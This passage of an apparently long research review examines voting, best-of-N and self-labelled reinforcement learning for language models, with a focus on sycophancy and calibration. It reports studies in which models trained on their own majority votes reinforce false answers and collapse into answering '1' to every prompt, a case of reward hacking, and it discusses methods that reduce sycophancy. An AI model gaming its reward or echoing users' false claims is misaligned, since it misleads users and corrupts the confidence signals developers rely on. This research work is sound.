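No published study appears to have compared all four kinds of rule on an honesty measure using the same candidates. BrokenMath measured sycophancy, but only for self-judging and stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* measured calibration for best-of-N and voting, but not sycophancy.

A researcher could fill this gap with 1,000 factual questions like the one about the bridge. Each question would have three versions, in which the user gives no opinion, makes a false claim or makes a correct claim. A model would write 64 candidates for each version and state its confidence in each candidate. The researcher would apply a vote, the model's own judgement, a document search and a reward model to the same subsets of 4, 16 and 64 candidates. The average over all the candidates would be the single-sample baseline.

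For each rule, the researcher would record accuracy, how often the returned answer repeats the false claim, how often right and wrong answers each express doubt, and the calibration error of the stated confidence. The neutral version would help separate sycophancy from ordinary mistakes, and the version with a correct claim would show whether a rule penalises all agreement.

Two details could distort the results. A vote chooses a year but not the wording, so the researcher would have to decide which of the candidates with that year to return, for instance by picking one at random. The document search may also reject every candidate, and the researcher should report those cases separately. Otherwise, a rule that returns answers only to easy questions would look more honest than the rest.

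The experiment would need 192,000 answers, fewer than Ding's participants collected. If a rule's effect on sycophancy varied between questions with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the margin of error on the average effect would be about 2.5 points, small enough to detect effects as large as those of self-judging on BrokenMath.

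## Training on votes and selected answers

The selection rules compared so far leave the model unchanged, so a developer who finds a fault in one can switch to another. Training the model on selected answers changes its weights so that it gives the favoured answers more often in single samples, even without a vote or a reward model.

### A majority vote as the reward

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions without using the known answers. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the same questions it will be tested on. Each round has four steps:

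1. The model writes 64 responses to a question.
2. A program takes the most frequent final answer as the label.
3. The program keeps 32 of the responses and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it does not.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make the rewarded responses more likely.

The updated model then writes new responses, so the labels can change during training.

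Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-sample accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA Diamond it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, while the other five models in the main comparison gained 1 to 5 points.

Part of the gain in mathematics probably comes from finishing answers properly. Before training, the 1.5B version of the model solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, compared with 36.3% of the medium ones. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, those responses averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct.

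### How a 55% majority becomes unanimous

Suppose the bridge question had only two possible answers, and the model gave the user's false year, 1932, in 55% of samples and the right year, 1937, in 45%. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what happens to the majority answer's share, p, if the model trains on one vote until it has nothing more to gain:

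new share = p × exp(1/β) / (p × exp(1/β) + 1 - p)

Here β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. The formula multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β), whether or not that answer is right. Real training takes one step per vote and moves the odds only part of that distance. The table assumes each update multiplies the odds by 1.5.

| Updates | Accuracy if 1932 starts with 55% | Accuracy if 1937 starts with 55% |
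|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 55% |
| 1 | 35% | 65% |
| 2 | 27% | 73% |
| 5 | 10% | 90% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 98.6% |

He and colleagues prove that the winning answer's share approaches 100% if every update raises it and the same answer keeps winning the vote. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a similar result and counts it as reward hacking when the winning answer is wrong. On close questions, the same answer may not keep winning. With a 55/45 split and 64 samples, the first vote picks the minority answer about one time in five, so an early run of lucky votes could lead the model to the right year.

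After this training, all the samples agree, so the user also loses the warning that an agreement rate of 55% would have given. If the majority answer was right on 70% of questions and training made every sample give that answer, the agreement rate would be 100% on every question and its calibration error would be 0.30.

The usual measurement of amplification would also miss the change. The trained model gives 1932 in nearly every sample and nearly every vote, so the difference between the two rates is close to zero. To detect the change, a developer would have to compare the trained model with the model before training.

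### When wrong labels do little harm

Zuo and colleagues found that single samples from the trained model were more accurate than a vote over 64 samples from the original model. The two-answer calculation would instead limit single samples to about the accuracy of the original model's votes, because it treats each question separately.

One reason they give is that a wrong label can still produce correct rewards. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the first labels were right, but 92% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. The model's most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its responses, so most wrong responses differed from the wrong label and correctly received 0. Giving every response 0 would have been right about 87% of the time, so 92% is only a modest improvement. On the original bridge question, with its 30/55/15 split, the label 1932 would reward the false answer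 and penalise the right one, so only the 15% of scattered errors would get the correct reward.

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer a more general explanation. Each update combines the effects of many questions on the same weights. In their measurements, each question contributed less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong labels therefore tend to cancel out, unless they push the model in similar directions.

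They tested this by comparing the direction of each update with the direction true labels would give, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Majority voting scored 0.997. Randomly reversing 20% of the correct rewards left the score at about 1, but reversing the same share by a rule based on response length cut it to 0.29. When the length rule reversed 31% of the rewards, the score fell to -0.13, which means the updates pushed the model away from the right direction.

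Wilson and colleagues expect vote rewards to fail on widely shared misconceptions, but they tested only mathematics. Sycophantic errors could be just as damaging, because rewarding the model for agreeing with users' false claims reinforces the same behaviour each time, even though the claims differ from question to question.

Their figures also come closest to measuring calibration. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each kind of reward. With vote rewards, the average agreement rate exceeded single-sample accuracy by 9 percentage points at first and by 15 at the end. With true labels, the gap stayed at 9 to 10 points. Agreement therefore grew faster than accuracy with vote rewards, though this gap is not a calibration error, which would compare agreement with the accuracy of the winning answers. The accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote rewards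 and to 84.5% with true labels.

### Agreement whatever the question

Longer training can cause a worse failure, in which the model stops answering the question. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority answers. Its accuracy on separate competition problems peaked at about double that of the original model. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 mathematics problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with true labels continued to improve the model.

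After 1,200 steps, the model wrote incoherent text and answered 1 to every prompt. The vote reward had jumped just as accuracy fell, because when every sample answers 1, every sample matches the majority vote. Shafayat and colleagues show the fall in accuracy only in graphs, but a model that always answers 1 is right only on problems whose answer is 1.

In the two-answer example, the model becomes certain of its most likely answer to each question. Here it has learned to give the same answer to every question, which earns the maximum reward without any mathematics. The researchers did not measure calibration, but it would be about as bad as possible, with agreement near 100% and accuracy near zero.

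The same pattern appeared in later experiments with other models. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO and varied the temperature, the number of samples and other settings. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse, and even the most stable settings only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps. They also found that the share of rewards matching those from true answers fell to almost zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and that the original Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40.

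Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that only models specialised in mathematics improved with vote rewards. Qwen2.5-3B improved at first on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Zuo and colleagues had reported gains for Llama models too, but in that comparison they tested the models on the same questions used for training.

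### Preventing the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, and 1% of the DAPO problems was enough for this. The second was to take all the labels from votes by the original model. A model that always answers 1 is then rewarded only where the original majority answer was 1, and training stayed stable with similar peak accuracy. The last was to train on only the easiest third of the problems. Choosing the problems on which the model's answers agreed most required no known answers and prevented a collapse during three passes through the data.

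Small training sets also help prevent collapse. He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but consistent reward hacking with 512 or more. They then trained on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong. Accuracy on other tests still improved, but after 100 steps all 32 training labels were wrong, even as agreement rose. A model can therefore avoid collapse and still reinforce its own mistakes.

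Earlier training also matters. Rahman and colleagues got a small Llama model to benefit from vote rewards by first training it on worked reasoning. Training it on the same problems with only the final solutions did not help.

Other methods change how the vote becomes a reward. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the spread of answers, whereas a simple label is the same for a 33-to-31 vote as for a unanimous one. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and also labels some answers as wrong. The method in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes more cautious updates after close votes. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

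Treating close votes with caution protects against labels that might change with a new batch of samples. It does not help when 90% of samples repeat the same false claim, because that vote looks reliable. Wang and colleagues conclude that identifying such errors generally requires outside evidence.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds such evidence by using tools to check answers before the vote determines the reward. This can stop a popular false answer from gaining votes each round, unless the tools make the same mistake as the model.

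### Best-of-N winners and training for a later vote

Developers can also train a model to imitate the answers that best-of-N selects, so that one sample approximates the result of many. *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) cites a method called BoNBoN that does this. The method saves computation when the model is in use, but a model that imitates these answers well will also copy the reward model's mistakes.

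In the earlier example, 2% of samples defended 1932 in polished prose, and best-of-64 returned such a defence 73% of the time. A model trained to imitate best-of-64 perfectly would write one in 73% of its single samples. If the developer then applied best-of-4 to that model with the same reward model, the system would return a polished defence more than 99% of the time.

Ousherovitch and Tewari instead train a model for the selection rule that will later be applied to its samples. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps pushing the probability of a right answer towards 100%. But a right answer with a probability of 35% will usually win a vote over many samples if the next most likely answer has only 10%, so further training on it is largely wasted.

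Their method therefore gives less weight to questions on which the right answer already tends to win. It approximates winning as getting at least k of N votes. With N = 8 and k = 3, the formula multiplies the usual training signal by about 2.2 when the right answer's share is 20%, 0.8 at 50% and 0.03 at 80%.

They tested this with Mistral-7B on the MATH benchmark. A 64-sample vote was 23.9% accurate after ordinary fine-tuning and 24.9 to 26.2% accurate after the three versions of vote-aware training. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the evidence for an improvement is weak.

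The claim that this training "suppresses overconfidence" is about a version designed for coverage rather than voting. That version raised coverage at 64 samples from 59.8% to 67.6% but lowered single-sample accuracy from 15.8% to 13.5%. "Overconfidence" here means putting more probability than necessary on right answers to easy questions, so suppressing it does not establish better calibration. Vote-aware training could even make agreement between samples understate how likely an answer is to be right, because it stops strengthening right answers once they have enough votes to win.

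### Rewarding unexpectedly common answers

A reward based on the model's own samples does not have to favour the majority. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method for scoring survey answers when nobody knows the right ones. The method builds on the same idea as the "surprisingly popular" rule, but the paper uses the score to train the model instead of to select an answer.

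The model responds several times to a true-or-false question while the user presses a view. Each response gives an answer and predicts what percentage of the group will answer "true". The first part of its score is

information score = log(actual share of the answer / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of the group's predictions. A second part rewards accurate predictions.

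Suppose 55% of responses accept the user's claim that the bridge opened in 1932, but every response predicts that 65% will. Accepting the claim scores log(0.55 / 0.65), or -0.17, and rejecting it scores log(0.45 / 0.35), or +0.25. A majority vote would instead reward only the responses that accept the claim. If every response predicted 45% acceptance, accepting the claim would score +0.20 and rejecting it -0.20, so the answer this method rewards depends on the predicted share as well as the actual one.

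On the researchers' true-or-false test, the model reversed 4% of its answers under user pressure, down from 23%, and its accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The method performed about as well as two methods that train on known answers and better than a third method, but it used much more computation.

Removing the reward for accurate predictions eliminated the benefit. One likely reason is that, without this reward, the model can raise a response's score by predicting that few other responses will share its answer. A variant that uses no predictions and rewards rarer answers more also reduced sycophancy, while two others did not. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore suspect that the extra reward for rarer answers caused the reduction, but they compared the four variants on only one dataset.

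They also prove that, in a large enough group, a sycophantic answer scores lower on average than an honest one. The proof assumes that each response acts like a survey participant who has a private belief and tries to maximise their score. That belief comes from the model's training and may be false. If the model had learned that the bridge opened in 1932, the reward could encourage it to report that year honestly, but would give it no evidence that the correct year is 1937.
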